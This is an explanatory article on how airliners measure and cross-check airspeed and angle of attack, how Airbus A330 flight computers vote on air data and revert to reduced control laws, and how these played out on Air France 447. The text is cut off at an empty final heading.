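# How airliners react when their air data disagree, and what this teaches about learned systems

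## What are air data, and why are they measured more than once?

Air data are measurements of the air around an aircraft. The main ones are airspeed, altitude, Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). A wing's lift depends on how fast air flows over it, which satellite navigation cannot show because it gives speed over the ground. Airliners therefore carry their own air sensors. They carry several of each kind because any one can freeze, clog or break, and onboard computers compare the readings. Disagreement between the readings is harder to handle. Wrong air data started the sequences of events that led to the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 and of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Engineers who build software that learns from data face a related problem when its inputs become unreliable.

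### Airspeed and Mach number

Aircraft calculate airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a tube that points forward, captures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Static ports, small holes in the side of the fuselage, admit the ordinary pressure of the atmosphere at that height. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, explains that total pressure is static pressure plus dynamic pressure, which exists only because of motion. Subtracting static pressure from total pressure leaves the dynamic pressure, which at low speeds is close to ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the air and V is the speed.

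The result, after correction for instrument and installation errors, is calibrated airspeed. At altitude it is lower than the aircraft's true speed through the air, because an aircraft in thin air has to fly faster to produce the same pressure difference. The FAA handbook's rule of thumb for estimating true airspeed is to add 2 per cent to calibrated airspeed for every thousand feet of altitude. For a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots at 35,000 feet, this gives an estimate of 462 knots, one knot away from the properly calculated figure.

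Mach number comes from the same two pressures, taken as a ratio. Below the speed of sound the relation is

Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

where Pt is total pressure, Ps static pressure and M the Mach number. At Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed, total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure. At Mach 0.3 it is only 1.06 times.

A clogged probe can turn the first ratio into the second even though the aircraft's speed hasn't changed. Airliner probes have electric heaters and drain holes, but at high altitude ice crystals sometimes enter the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' report on Air France 447, describes how the crystals build up inside and the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure, usually for a minute or two. The error carries over into the quantities that the computer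 calculates from total pressure. The report gives the example of an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. When the probe ices up, the Mach number drops to 0.3 and the calibrated airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97. The indicated altitude falls by about 300 feet, because the computer uses Mach number to correct the static pressure. The calculated wind changes from a headwind to a tailwind of 249 knots.

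Other blockages are harder to notice. If both the opening and the drain hole clog, they trap the pressure inside, and the airspeed reading stops responding to speed. It rises when the aircraft climbs and falls when it descends, but in level flight it can look normal. A blocked static port freezes the altimeter and makes the airspeed read too low above the altitude where the port became blocked and too high below it.

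### Angle of attack and the stall

A small vane on the forward fuselage swings to line up with the passing air, and a sensor measures the vane's angle to give the angle of attack. This differs from pitch, which is the angle of the aircraft's body to the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a high angle of attack because it meets the air from below.

A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack grows, up to a critical angle. Past that angle the wing stalls, meaning the flow over its upper surface becomes turbulent and lift drops quickly. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle. An A330 normally flies at between 1 and 10 degrees, and at 2 or 3 degrees in cruise, according to *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the Qantas 72 accident.

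At altitude, an airliner has little margin before it stalls. According to the BEA report, the A330's normal angle of attack at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers its stall warning, a gap equivalent to some 40 knots of airspeed. Like most airliners, the A330 does not display angle of attack to its pilots. When the crew relies mainly on the stall warning to avoid a stall, a marker on the airspeed scale shows roughly where the warning will sound, but the marker disappears if the flight control computers reject the air data. A crew that loses its airspeed may therefore also lose this indirect indication of how close the wing is to stalling.

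### From the sensors to the controls

On the A330, air data modules turn the pressures into electrical signals and send them to an air data inertial reference unit, or ADIRU, which calculates air data such as airspeed, Mach number and altitude. The ADIRU also receives the vane's signal directly and corrects it for the position of the flaps and slats. Another part of the unit uses accelerometers and rotation sensors to calculate the aircraft's position, attitude and motion. Errors in these inertial values carry over into later ones. Nearly every air data value, however, is a fresh measurement, so a brief error in one sample doesn't affect the next. The unit sends out airspeed eight times a second and angle of attack sixteen times.

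Several systems use these numbers at once:

- The flight control computers use them to position the control surfaces.
- The autopilot uses them to hold a height, speed or course.
- The warning system uses them to trigger stall and overspeed alarms.
- The cockpit displays show them to the crew. The captain's screen normally takes its data from ADIRU 1 and the first officer's from ADIRU 2, with ADIRU 3 as a spare that either pilot can select by hand.

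The autopilot and fly-by-wire control are easy to confuse. An autopilot flies a path that the crew has chosen, and the crew can switch it off. Fly-by-wire control carries out commands from either the pilot or the autopilot. In an A330, no mechanical linkage joins the pilot's sidestick to most of the control surfaces. The stick sends electrical signals to the flight control computers, which work out how far each surface should move. The three primary computers are called PRIMs. The autopilot sends its orders through the same computers, and they keep working when it disconnects and the pilot flies by hand. In normal operation they also apply envelope protections, such as pushing the nose down if the angle of attack grows too high, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Bad air data can therefore disconnect the autopilot and, separately, change how the aircraft responds to its pilot. The Boeing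 737 is an older design in which mechanical linkages still carry most of the pilot's commands to the hydraulics.

Each ADIRU tests itself and can mark its output as invalid, in which case the receiving computers ignore it. The ATSB report treats this as the easy case. A wrong value marked as valid is more dangerous, because the receiving computers can catch it only by comparing it with something else.

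### What a second and a third sensor add

The two aircraft families in the best-known accidents differ in how many sources of air data they can compare. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* lists as many pitot probes and static ports as an A330 has, but fewer vanes and ADIRUs. The earlier 737NG has the same probes, ports and vanes as the MAX, according to the FAA's slides *B737 Design Differences*.

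| Equipment | Airbus A330 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pitot probes | 3 | 3 |
| Static ports | 6 | 6 |
| Angle-of-attack vanes | 3 | 2 |
| Air temperature probes | 2 | 1 |
| ADIRUs | 3 | 2 |

The equal numbers in the top rows are a little misleading because the two aircraft use their third pitot probe differently. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the MAX's third probe and two of its static ports supply the standby instruments, so the ADIRUs use two pitot probes. On the A330, the third probe supplies both ADIRU 3 and the standby instrument. The computers therefore get three airspeeds, but a pilot who checks the standby instrument against ADIRU 3 is reading the same probe twice. Boeing has since developed an enhanced angle-of-attack system for the 737-10 and plans to retrofit it to other MAX models. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*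 (2026), the system will reduce erroneous air data and shorten the checklist pilots follow when it fails.

A computer with one sensor has nothing to check its reading against. Two sensors can reveal a fault by disagreeing, but if one reads 272 knots and the other 97, the numbers alone do not show which is right. A third reading of 270 suggests that the 97 is wrong. Using the middle value, here 270, limits the effect of a bad reading even before anyone has identified the fault. But both steps assume that sensors that agree are right. If two probes ice up in the same way and both read 97 knots, the middle value is 97 and the healthy probe looks faulty.

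Redundant sensors offer much less protection if they can fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three sensors goes wrong once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, two sensors will go wrong in the same hour about three times in a hundred million hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a shared cause that affects all three sensors at once, triple failures will happen about once in a million hours, more than thirty times as often as the independent double failures. Adding a fourth identical sensor would hardly change that rate, because the shared cause would affect it too.

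Some redundancy also protects against fewer faults than it seems to. Each A330 vane produces two electrical signals, and the ADIRU accepts the reading only if they agree. This check detects an electrical fault but not a vane that has frozen in place, since both signals would then give the same wrong angle.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A monitor that checks data can miss a fault or reject good data. Healthy sensors never agree exactly, and when an aircraft slips sideways through the air, vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage can give quite different readings even when both work. Designers therefore choose how large a disagreement to tolerate and for how long. Tighter limits catch small faults earlier but reject more good sensors.

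The A330's stall warning is an example of this tradeoff. Airbus set the warning threshold at 23 degrees for normal operation, when the envelope protections should already keep the aircraft out of a stall, to prevent needless alarms. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system also treats the angles of attack as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. According to the BEA report, a vane needs enough airflow to line up properly, so without this rule it might set off spurious warnings. The rule also prevents a warning if the aircraft really is stalled at those readings.

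Which error is worse depends on what happens after a function shuts down. An autopilot can disconnect and leave the flying to the crew, at least if the crew is ready. A fly-by-wire system has to keep working, because most of the control surfaces have no other connection to the pilot. Each A330 flight control computer therefore has two channels that perform the same calculation and compare results. If the results disagree for too long, that computer safely stops performing the task, and another takes over to keep the function running. Four computers are available to control the elevators, one at a time.

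The same reasoning applies to sensors. Two vanes are enough for a function that is allowed to switch off when they disagree, but a function that must keep using angle of attack needs a third vane or another way to tell which of the two is wrong.

### How rare a failure has to be

Certification rules make these choices quantitative. Manufacturers list the ways each system can fail, classify each failure by its worst effects, and show that the more severe failures are correspondingly rare. The current American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses four classes for failures that affect safety.

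| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
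| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The European guidance under which France certified the A330 in 1993 set the same limits for the two most severe classes. The A330 and the related A340 had together flown about 28 million hours when the ATSB published its report. In that many hours, a failure at the hazardous limit would occur about three times, and one at the catastrophic limit would most likely never occur.

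No test programme can fly a billion hours, so engineers reach such figures by combining the failure rates of individual parts. The result holds only if those parts fail independently. The FAA guidance also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, regardless of its probability, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Three sensors that one fault could disable together therefore count as one.

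The probability calculations leave out software errors and pilot errors. In its earlier guidance, from 1988, the FAA called it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing. Regulators instead examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the code. The FAA also does not consider it feasible at present to put a probability on pilot error. If pilots can recognise the failure and the required response does not overload them, safety analysts may assume that they will carry it out successfully.

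## How does an Airbus decide that its air data are wrong?

On an A330, two groups of computers check the air data separately. The PRIMs, which move the control surfaces, pick an airspeed for their own calculations and switch to a simpler control law if they cannot find one that passes their tests. The guidance computers, which run the autopilot, make their own comparisons and shut down their functions if too few sources pass. Ice in the probes can set off both responses within seconds of each other. This section describes the logic as it was in 2009, the year of the Air France 447 accident. Airbus has since changed parts of it.

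### How the PRIMs vote on airspeed

Each of the three ADIRUs sends the PRIMs an airspeed. According to the BEA, the PRIMs normally use the median. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the PRIMs reject it and use the average of the others. If those two then differ too much from each other, the PRIMs reject both and switch from normal law, the full control law used in ordinary flight, to a reduced one that Airbus calls alternate 2. This kind of automatic step down is called a reversion.

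The PRIMs also monitor the voted speed itself, which is the median or average they use. If it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, they revert to alternate 2 law. Airbus designed this check to detect ice in several probes at once. It works because an airliner can hardly slow down that fast. At 35,000 feet, 30 knots of calibrated airspeed is about 50 knots of true airspeed, and losing that in a second would take a deceleration of more than 2 g. A violent change of wind could also cause such a drop, but blocked probes are a likelier explanation.

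Suppose an A330 is cruising at a calibrated airspeed of about 272 knots. With invented readings, the rules work out like this:

| Situation | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | What the PRIMs do | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes healthy | 271 | 272 | 274 | Use the median, 272 | Normal |
| Probe 1 ices up | 97 | 272 | 274 | Reject 97 and use the average of the others, 273 | Normal |
| Probe 2 ices up later | Already rejected | 180 | 274 | Reject both remaining speeds | Alternate 2 |
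| Probes 1 and 2 ice up in the same second | 120 | 125 | 274 | Detect a fall in the median from 272 to 125 | Alternate 2 |

When only probe 1 fails, the switch to an average changes the voted speed by one knot. One pilot may see a wrong speed, but the aircraft handles as before.

When probe 2 fails later, the PRIMs discard both remaining speeds even though one is right. The 30-knot monitor might trip first, but only if probe 2 loses more than 60 knots in a second, because the average of the two speeds falls only half as far as the faulty reading.

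In the last row, voting alone would reject the correct reading of 274 knots, accept 122 knots, and keep the aircraft in normal law. Voting therefore needs a second monitor, which detects the fault from the sudden fall in the median. On Air France 447, this monitor triggered the reversion after two speeds collapsed within about a second and a half.

A slower failure could still get past both checks. If the speed readings from two probes fell together at 20 knots a second, they would never trip the 30-knot monitor, and they would agree closely enough to outvote the third. Air France's training notes covered this exceptional case, according to the BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009*. The computers would keep using the two wrong speeds, and the crew would have to notice the error.

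It is harder to establish how often probes fail in the same way at the same time. The BEA studied 13 earlier events in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Where the recorders held both the captain's speed and the standby instrument's, the two went wrong in different patterns or for different lengths of time, which suggests that probes seldom ice up identically. But in two of the events, two false speeds agreed for long enough that the crew could re-engage the autopilot.

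After the 30-knot monitor trips, the PRIMs apply alternate 2 law for a set time and then compare voted speeds to determine whether normal law can return. It returned in only one of the 13 events. The other 12 aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, although the longest continuous period of invalid speeds in the study was three minutes and twenty seconds. Staying in alternate law keeps the protections from switching on and off with doubtful data, but a brief probe fault can then remove them for hours.

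The PRIMs handle angle of attack by a different rule, which became important on Qantas 72.

### Why the autopilot drops out as well

Each of the A330's two guidance computers can run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director. The autopilot steers, and the autothrust adjusts engine power. The flight director draws two crossbars on each pilot's main display to show which way to steer. A pilot who keeps the bars centred by hand flies the path the guidance computer has calculated.

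A guidance computer needs air data from at least two ADIRUs and inertial data from at least two. It compares each value with the same value from the other two units and ignores a source that deviates too much. The autopilot therefore keeps flying when one airspeed is wrong. If the computer rejects two sources, it has too few left to calculate its orders.

If one guidance computer shuts down, the other takes over the autothrust and supplies the crossbars on both sides, but the autopilot disconnects if it was running on the failed computer. If both shut down, the crew loses all three functions. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected first. The crew lost the autothrust and crossbars a few seconds later, when the third airspeed reading also fell.

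The autopilot disconnects with a red message and an alarm known as the cavalry charge. The autothrust goes into thrust lock, which means the engines keep whatever thrust they had at that moment, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses a button on them. The locked thrust may not suit the aircraft's attitude, particularly if the autothrust had just reduced power. In five of the 13 events that the BEA studied, thrust lock stayed active for more than a minute.

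It can be worse for the autothrust to stay connected than to disconnect. In two of the events it stayed connected, and engine speed swung between 48 and 100 per cent, presumably because the autothrust was responding to false airspeeds.

The functions also come back by different rules. Once two air data sources agree again for about a second, the crossbars reappear automatically in heading and vertical speed modes, whatever modes the crew was using before. The autopilot and autothrust become available at the same point, but a pilot has to press a button to engage them. An A330 can fly on autopilot even in alternate law, and the crews in all 13 events could use the autopilot again.

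Agreement between two sources is weak evidence that the air data have recovered, because two partly blocked probes can give the same speed when it is far too low. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017), an order from the European regulator, warns that the autopilot might then command an abrupt change in pitch. EASA first had Airbus amend the flight manual to help crews follow the right procedure. From 2011 it required new PRIM software that prevents the autopilot from engaging while the airspeed is unreliable.

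### What each control law does

In normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, measured in g. With the stick released, the computers hold 1 g and trim the horizontal tail automatically, so the aircraft keeps a nearly steady path. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate. The computers work out how to move the control surfaces and also apply the envelope protections. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* gives limits of 30 degrees nose up, 15 degrees nose down and 67 degrees of bank, even with the stick fully over.

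The other laws remove parts of this arrangement. The PRIMs use alternate 2B, a variant of alternate 2, after rejecting all three air data sources.

| Law | Stick in pitch | Stick in roll | Protections that remain | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Pitch attitude, bank, load factor, high speed and high angle of attack | Protection speeds marked on the speed scale |
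| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor and bank, with weaker speed functions | "PROT LOST" message |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor, with weaker speed functions after some failures | "PROT LOST" message |
| Alternate 2B | Load factor, with some settings fixed for 330 knots | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor only | "PROT LOST" message, red "SPD LIM" flag, no protection speeds |
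| Direct | Position of the elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None | A need to trim by hand |
| Abnormal attitude | Load factor, without automatic trim | Position of ailerons and spoilers, with maximum authority | Load factor only | "PROT LOST" message |

The weaker speed functions differ from real protections. In alternate 1, for example, the computers lower the nose when airspeed gets low, but the aircraft can still stall. This function uses airspeed, whereas the normal-law protection uses angle of attack. It would be a poor function to keep after an airspeed failure, and alternate 2B drops it.

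Losing all three airspeeds does not put the aircraft in direct law. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 paper by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes direct law as the result of losing all three ADIRUs, but a whole ADIRU also supplies inertial data. Load-factor control depends mainly on measurements of the aircraft's motion, so it can continue when only the air data are bad. SKYbrary's list of triggers for direct law fits this explanation, since it includes the failure of all three inertial units.

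Traverse and colleagues also described an intermediate case, in which only one ADIRU is left. The flight control computers can partly check its output against independent sources such as an accelerometer. They keep load-factor control, but warnings replace the protections.

The abnormal-attitude law applies when an aircraft has left its normal range of flight, for instance by banking more than 125 degrees. The PRIMs then provide simple control with plenty of authority, because the protections might hamper a recovery. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a page for student pilots, lists other triggers, including a pitch of more than 50 degrees nose up, an airspeed below 60 to 90 knots and an angle of attack above 30 to 40 degrees. After the PRIMs have rejected all the air data, however, only inertial measurements such as pitch and bank can trigger this law, so an extreme angle of attack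 no longer can.

### Why give up the protections?

False data are more dangerous in a protection than in a warning because a protection can override the pilot. A pilot can ignore a false stall warning, but if the high-angle-of-attack protection acts on the same false reading, the computers lower the nose themselves.

Angle-of-attack vanes have caused this kind of failure. On one flight, all the vanes jammed during the climb, and the protection activated later as the Mach number rose, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014). A wing's safe angle of attack decreases with speed. The A330's stall-warning threshold in alternate law, for example, falls from about 10 degrees at Mach 0.3 to 4 degrees at Mach 0.8. A vane that jams at a harmless angle early in a climb can therefore exceed the limit later without moving. According to EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014), two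 vanes blocked at the same angle are enough to activate the protection.

AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), a trade-press report, quotes the regulator's description of the worst case, in which the computers command a continuous nose-down pitch that even full back stick cannot stop. The interim remedy began with the crew switching off two of the three air data sources. The PRIMs cannot stay in normal law with only one source, so this forced the reversion that the computers had failed to make because the jammed vanes agreed with each other.

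False airspeed could do similar harm. According to SKYbrary, high-speed protection applies a steady nose-up order and reduces the pilot's ability to push the nose down. If pressure were trapped inside two probes, their readings would rise as the aircraft climbed. The protection could then raise the nose in response to a false overspeed, making the aircraft climb and the false reading rise further while the real speed fell.

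Even ordinary control requires a rough estimate of airspeed, because the force on an elevator grows with the square of airspeed. If a computer used an airspeed of 97 knots when the true figure was 272, it could move the elevator nearly eight times too far, assuming it scaled the movement in inverse proportion to that force. Alternate 2B avoids this problem by fixing some of its pitch settings for 330 knots, the maximum speed with the flaps retracted. Under the same assumption, the elevator would be somewhat less effective than intended at 272 knots and about a fifth as effective at 150. This matches the BEA's description of an aircraft that handles almost as in normal law at ordinary speeds but can respond unusually when it is very slow.

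Airbus applied similar reasoning to the computers themselves. The A330 has two secondary computers that can take over from the PRIMs. Traverse and colleagues describe the secondary computers' software as more robust because it is simpler, with fewer functions such as envelope protections.

### What the pilots lose

The protection against stalling disappears just as the pilots lose the airspeed readings that would help them avoid a stall. They still have the stall warning, which uses the highest valid angle of attack, but it depends partly on the same faulty probes because its threshold varies with the highest valid Mach number. One healthy probe is enough to keep the threshold right. If all three ice up, the calculated Mach number drops and the threshold can rise from about 4 degrees to about 10, so the warning may come late or stop too soon.

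The reversion also brings more stall warnings during ordinary turbulence, because a gust can easily raise the angle of attack to the lower threshold that applies in alternate law. The warning sounded in nine of the 13 events the BEA studied. In eight of those, turbulence was enough to explain it without any marked movement of the controls. These warnings were brief and the aircraft were not about to stall, which can make pilots less likely to believe the next warning.

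A less visible loss is the ability to feel speed through the stick. On a conventional aircraft trimmed for one speed, the nose tends to drop as the aircraft slows. The pilot has to pull back farther and farther to hold altitude, and so can feel the aircraft slowing. Engineers call this positive static stability. The A330 doesn't have it in normal law, because the computers trim the aircraft and hold 1 g whatever the speed. Regulators accepted this because the protections would prevent a stall.

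Alternate 2B removes the protections but keeps the automatic trim. If thrust is too low to maintain speed, the computers keep raising the nose to hold 1 g, and the angle of attack grows until the wing stalls. The BEA notes that this can happen with no input on the stick. Direct law, which is more basic, has no automatic trim and handles more like a conventional aircraft. Alternate 2B is easier to fly from moment to moment than direct law, but it gives the pilot less indication that the speed is changing. The BEA considered that this missing feedback could have contributed to the Air France 447 pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

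The stick also behaves differently for roll and pitch. In alternate 2 and 2B, the pilot has to correct every tendency to roll, without aileron trim to help. In pitch, the aircraft nearly holds its path on its own and needs only small inputs. A pilot working hard to keep the wings level in turbulence therefore has to be gentle with the same stick when controlling pitch.

The crew could learn little of this from the cockpit displays. The message for every kind of alternate law includes "PROT LOST", even though load-factor protection remains and other protections may too. The clearest sign of alternate 2B is a small red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale, and the scale still shows the current speed reading, whether or not it is correct. The central warning screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change of law, but in 2009 it had no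 message indicating that the computers had rejected the airspeeds.

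## What happened on Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected?

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, in the dark, near the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer. The captain had gone to rest, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots in the cockpit was flying from the right-hand seat. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, and the PRIMs reverted to alternate 2B law. The recording ends 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, when the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

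Search teams recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash. The data recorder held about 1,300 parameters, but not the speed on the right-hand display or the positions of the flight director's crossbars. The BEA partly reconstructed those from the memory chips of the guidance computers.

### From disconnection to the sea

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying took over and corrected with large stick movements, which kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. At the same time, the pilot pulled the stick back. The false Mach number had just made the indicated altitude fall by about 300 feet and the instruments show a descent of about 600 feet per minute. The BEA suggests the pilot may have been trying to regain the cruising level, although this would not explain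 why the pilot kept making nose-up inputs.

| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Indicated speed | Pitch (nose up) | Angle of attack | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | Falls from 275 to 60 kt on the left display | About 2.5° earlier in cruise | Not given | Autopilot disconnects |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | False | Rising to 11° | Not given | The other co-pilot announces the loss of the speeds |
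| 02:10:36 | Above 37,000 ft | 223 kt on the left display | Decreasing | About 4° | Left display recovers |
| 02:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | Correct on the left display only | 7° | About 6° | Continuous stall warning begins |
| About 02:11:06 | Near the peak of 38,000 ft | 185 kt | Reaches 16° | Reaches 16° | All three speed displays agree |
| About 02:11:45 | About 35,000 ft | Invalid | Up to 15° | Over 40° | Stall warning stops just after the captain returns |
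| About 02:12:17 | Below 31,500 ft | Becomes valid again | Decreasing | Decreasing, but at least 35° | Pilot lowers the nose and the stall warning returns |
| 02:14:28 | Sea level | Not given | 16° | Not given | Recording ends |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed. If thrust and drag cancel out, ½v² + gh stays constant, where v is the speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. On that basis, climbing from 35,000 to 37,500 feet would slow an aircraft from Mach 0.80 to about 0.69. When the left display recovered, it showed Mach 0.68, according to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary of the investigators' early findings. The rate of climb had peaked at 7,000 feet per minute, then dropped to 700 as the pilot eased the nose down. The other co-pilot had noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent.

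The aircraft was still climbing when the continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The BEA considers that only a descent could have brought the aircraft back within its safe range at that point, because even full thrust could not overcome the drag at such a high angle of attack. Momentum carried the aircraft a little higher before it began to fall. In the last recorded values, it was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving over the sea at 107 knots with its nose 16 degrees up.

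The false speeds were much briefer than the stall. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. By about 02:11:06 all three were correct, with more than three minutes of flight remaining. The stall caused the later invalid speeds.

The right-hand display was in front of the pilot flying. The other co-pilot switched it from ADIRU 2 to ADIRU 3, apparently to give him a good speed. But the probe that supplied ADIRU 2 had cleared by 02:10:46 at the latest, while the one that supplied ADIRU 3 was still iced up, so the switch kept the display wrong for some 20 seconds longer. The left-hand display had recovered 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning, but the standby instrument still disagreed with it, and nothing in the cockpit showed which was correct.

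### What would the aircraft have done without the pilot's inputs?

The BEA simulated the aircraft's behaviour between 02:10:00 and 02:10:54 to separate the effects of the pilot, the turbulence and the control law. The investigators fed the recorded stick and thrust inputs into Airbus's aerodynamic model, then added a steady 15-knot headwind and a series of gusts so that the simulation matched the recorded flight. The simulation stops at 02:10:54 because the model is valid only for conditions that Airbus had flight-tested.

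The results showed that the gust caused the first roll to the right, but that the pilot's inputs caused the later rolling and most of the movement in pitch. Turbulence added variations of only about 0.2 g and eased after about 25 seconds. Without stick inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude.

This is good evidence that the reversion did not itself cause the climb. It is also consistent with alternate 2B, which keeps load-factor control in pitch.

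But the simulation does not show that the aircraft could have flown safely for long without a pilot. Someone still had to correct the roll, using the same stick that controlled pitch. The engines were also producing too little thrust for level flight, so unless thrust was increased, the aircraft would have slowed until the wing stalled, even with the stick untouched. The simulation covered less than a minute, so it cannot show how long that would have taken.

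The reversion from normal law made the stall possible by removing the angle-of-attack protection, which had limited what the pilot's inputs could do. With that protection working, the aircraft would not have stalled even with the stick held fully back. Airbus had reasons for removing it when the air data were doubtful, but on this flight the angle-of-attack vanes were working when the aircraft approached the stall. One of the three responded somewhat sluggishly after 02:11, but this did not affect the other systems.

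In a second simulation, the BEA calculated how the elevators and horizontal tail should have moved in response to the pilots' inputs. The results matched the recording until the end of the flight, so the flight control computers were following their control law correctly. After the continuous stall warning began, the automatic trim, which is part of that law, moved the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The tail stayed there until impact, which made the nose harder to lower. The abnormal-attitude law, which has no automatic trim, never activated.

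### What did the crew see and hear?

The PRIMs had detected the airspeed fault, but the central warning screen showed the crew only its consequences. The screen had seven lines for messages. When the messages didn't all fit, a green arrow showed that some were hidden, and the crew had to deal with the first ones and clear them to see the rest. New messages kept changing the order, which made the list harder to read. The other co-pilot read out some of the messages, including the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law.

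One line gave a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82 but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think, wrongly, that the aircraft was in danger of flying too fast. Raising the nose is a natural response to that danger.

The aircraft also automatically sent Air France maintenance messages that pointed to the cause but were not available to the pilots. At 05:17, about three hours after the crash, an airline maintenance officer looked at them and said the problem seemed to be in the pitot probes.

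A clear message might not have saved the flight, because both pilots noticed that something was wrong with the speeds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". The BEA is not sure whether this referred to the airspeed itself or to the limit speeds, which had disappeared from the scale. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives set values for pitch and thrust. A message naming the fault would at least have connected what they saw with that procedure.

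#### The altitude alert and the thrust lock

An alarm called the C-chord sounds when an aircraft leaves its selected altitude. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, the C-chord sounded for 34 seconds, 31 of them without a break, while the stall warning sounded for about two seconds. The C-chord was correct, since the aircraft was climbing away from its selected altitude, but the BEA concluded that it saturated the cockpit with sound and may have masked the continuous stall warning when that warning began.

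The pilots could have silenced the altitude alert by pressing the Master Warning button, which was not lit. At 02:10:47 one of them pressed the button next to it, Master Caution, which was lit in amber. The pilot may have pressed the lit button by reflex, or may have been trying to stop the noise.

The thrust lock also held the engine fans at 84 per cent of their reference speed, when level flight needed about 95 per cent. The crew had selected a slightly lower speed for the turbulence, so the autothrust had reduced power just before it disconnected. The pilot flying released the lock after 13 seconds and increased the thrust, but by then the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. The low thrust made the loss of speed worse, though the rough energy calculation suggests that it mattered much less than the climb.

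#### The flight director

The flight director's crossbars caused a less obvious problem. Because nobody switched the flight director off, they kept disappearing and coming back as the air data sources diverged and agreed again. The BEA reconstructed the sequence for the first two minutes:

| Time | Crossbars | Vertical order |
|---|---|---|
| Until 02:10:08 | Visible | Hold the cruising altitude |
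| 02:10:08 to 02:10:17 | Hidden | None |
| 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 | Visible | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 02:10:21 to 02:10:26 | Hidden | None |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Visible | Climb at 6,000 ft per minute |
| 02:10:36 to 02:10:42 | Hidden | None |
| 02:10:42 to 02:10:43 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft per minute |
| 02:10:43 to 02:10:47 | Hidden | None |
| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft per minute |

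The crew had not selected either of these climbs. When the crossbars reappeared at 02:10:26, their target was about the aircraft's current rate of climb, so the pilot's own deviation became the path to follow. The only sign of the new mode was a small text change at the top of the display. The horizontal bar at first indicated that the pilot should lower the nose, because the aircraft was pitched up too far even for this target, but later indicated that he should raise it.

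The flight director's last climb order is the most important because it remained visible for nearly all of the 54-second stall warning. The warning required the pilot to lower the nose, but the flight director bars indicated that he should raise it to about 12.5 degrees. According to the BEA, the same figure appeared in the stall-warning procedure for take-off, which may have made it seem right. The aircraft's pitch stayed close to the bar, and on average slightly above it. This is consistent with the pilot trying to follow the bars but doesn't prove that he was, and the BEA was not certain that the crew noticed the bars reappear.

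#### Signs of a stall that could look like overspeed

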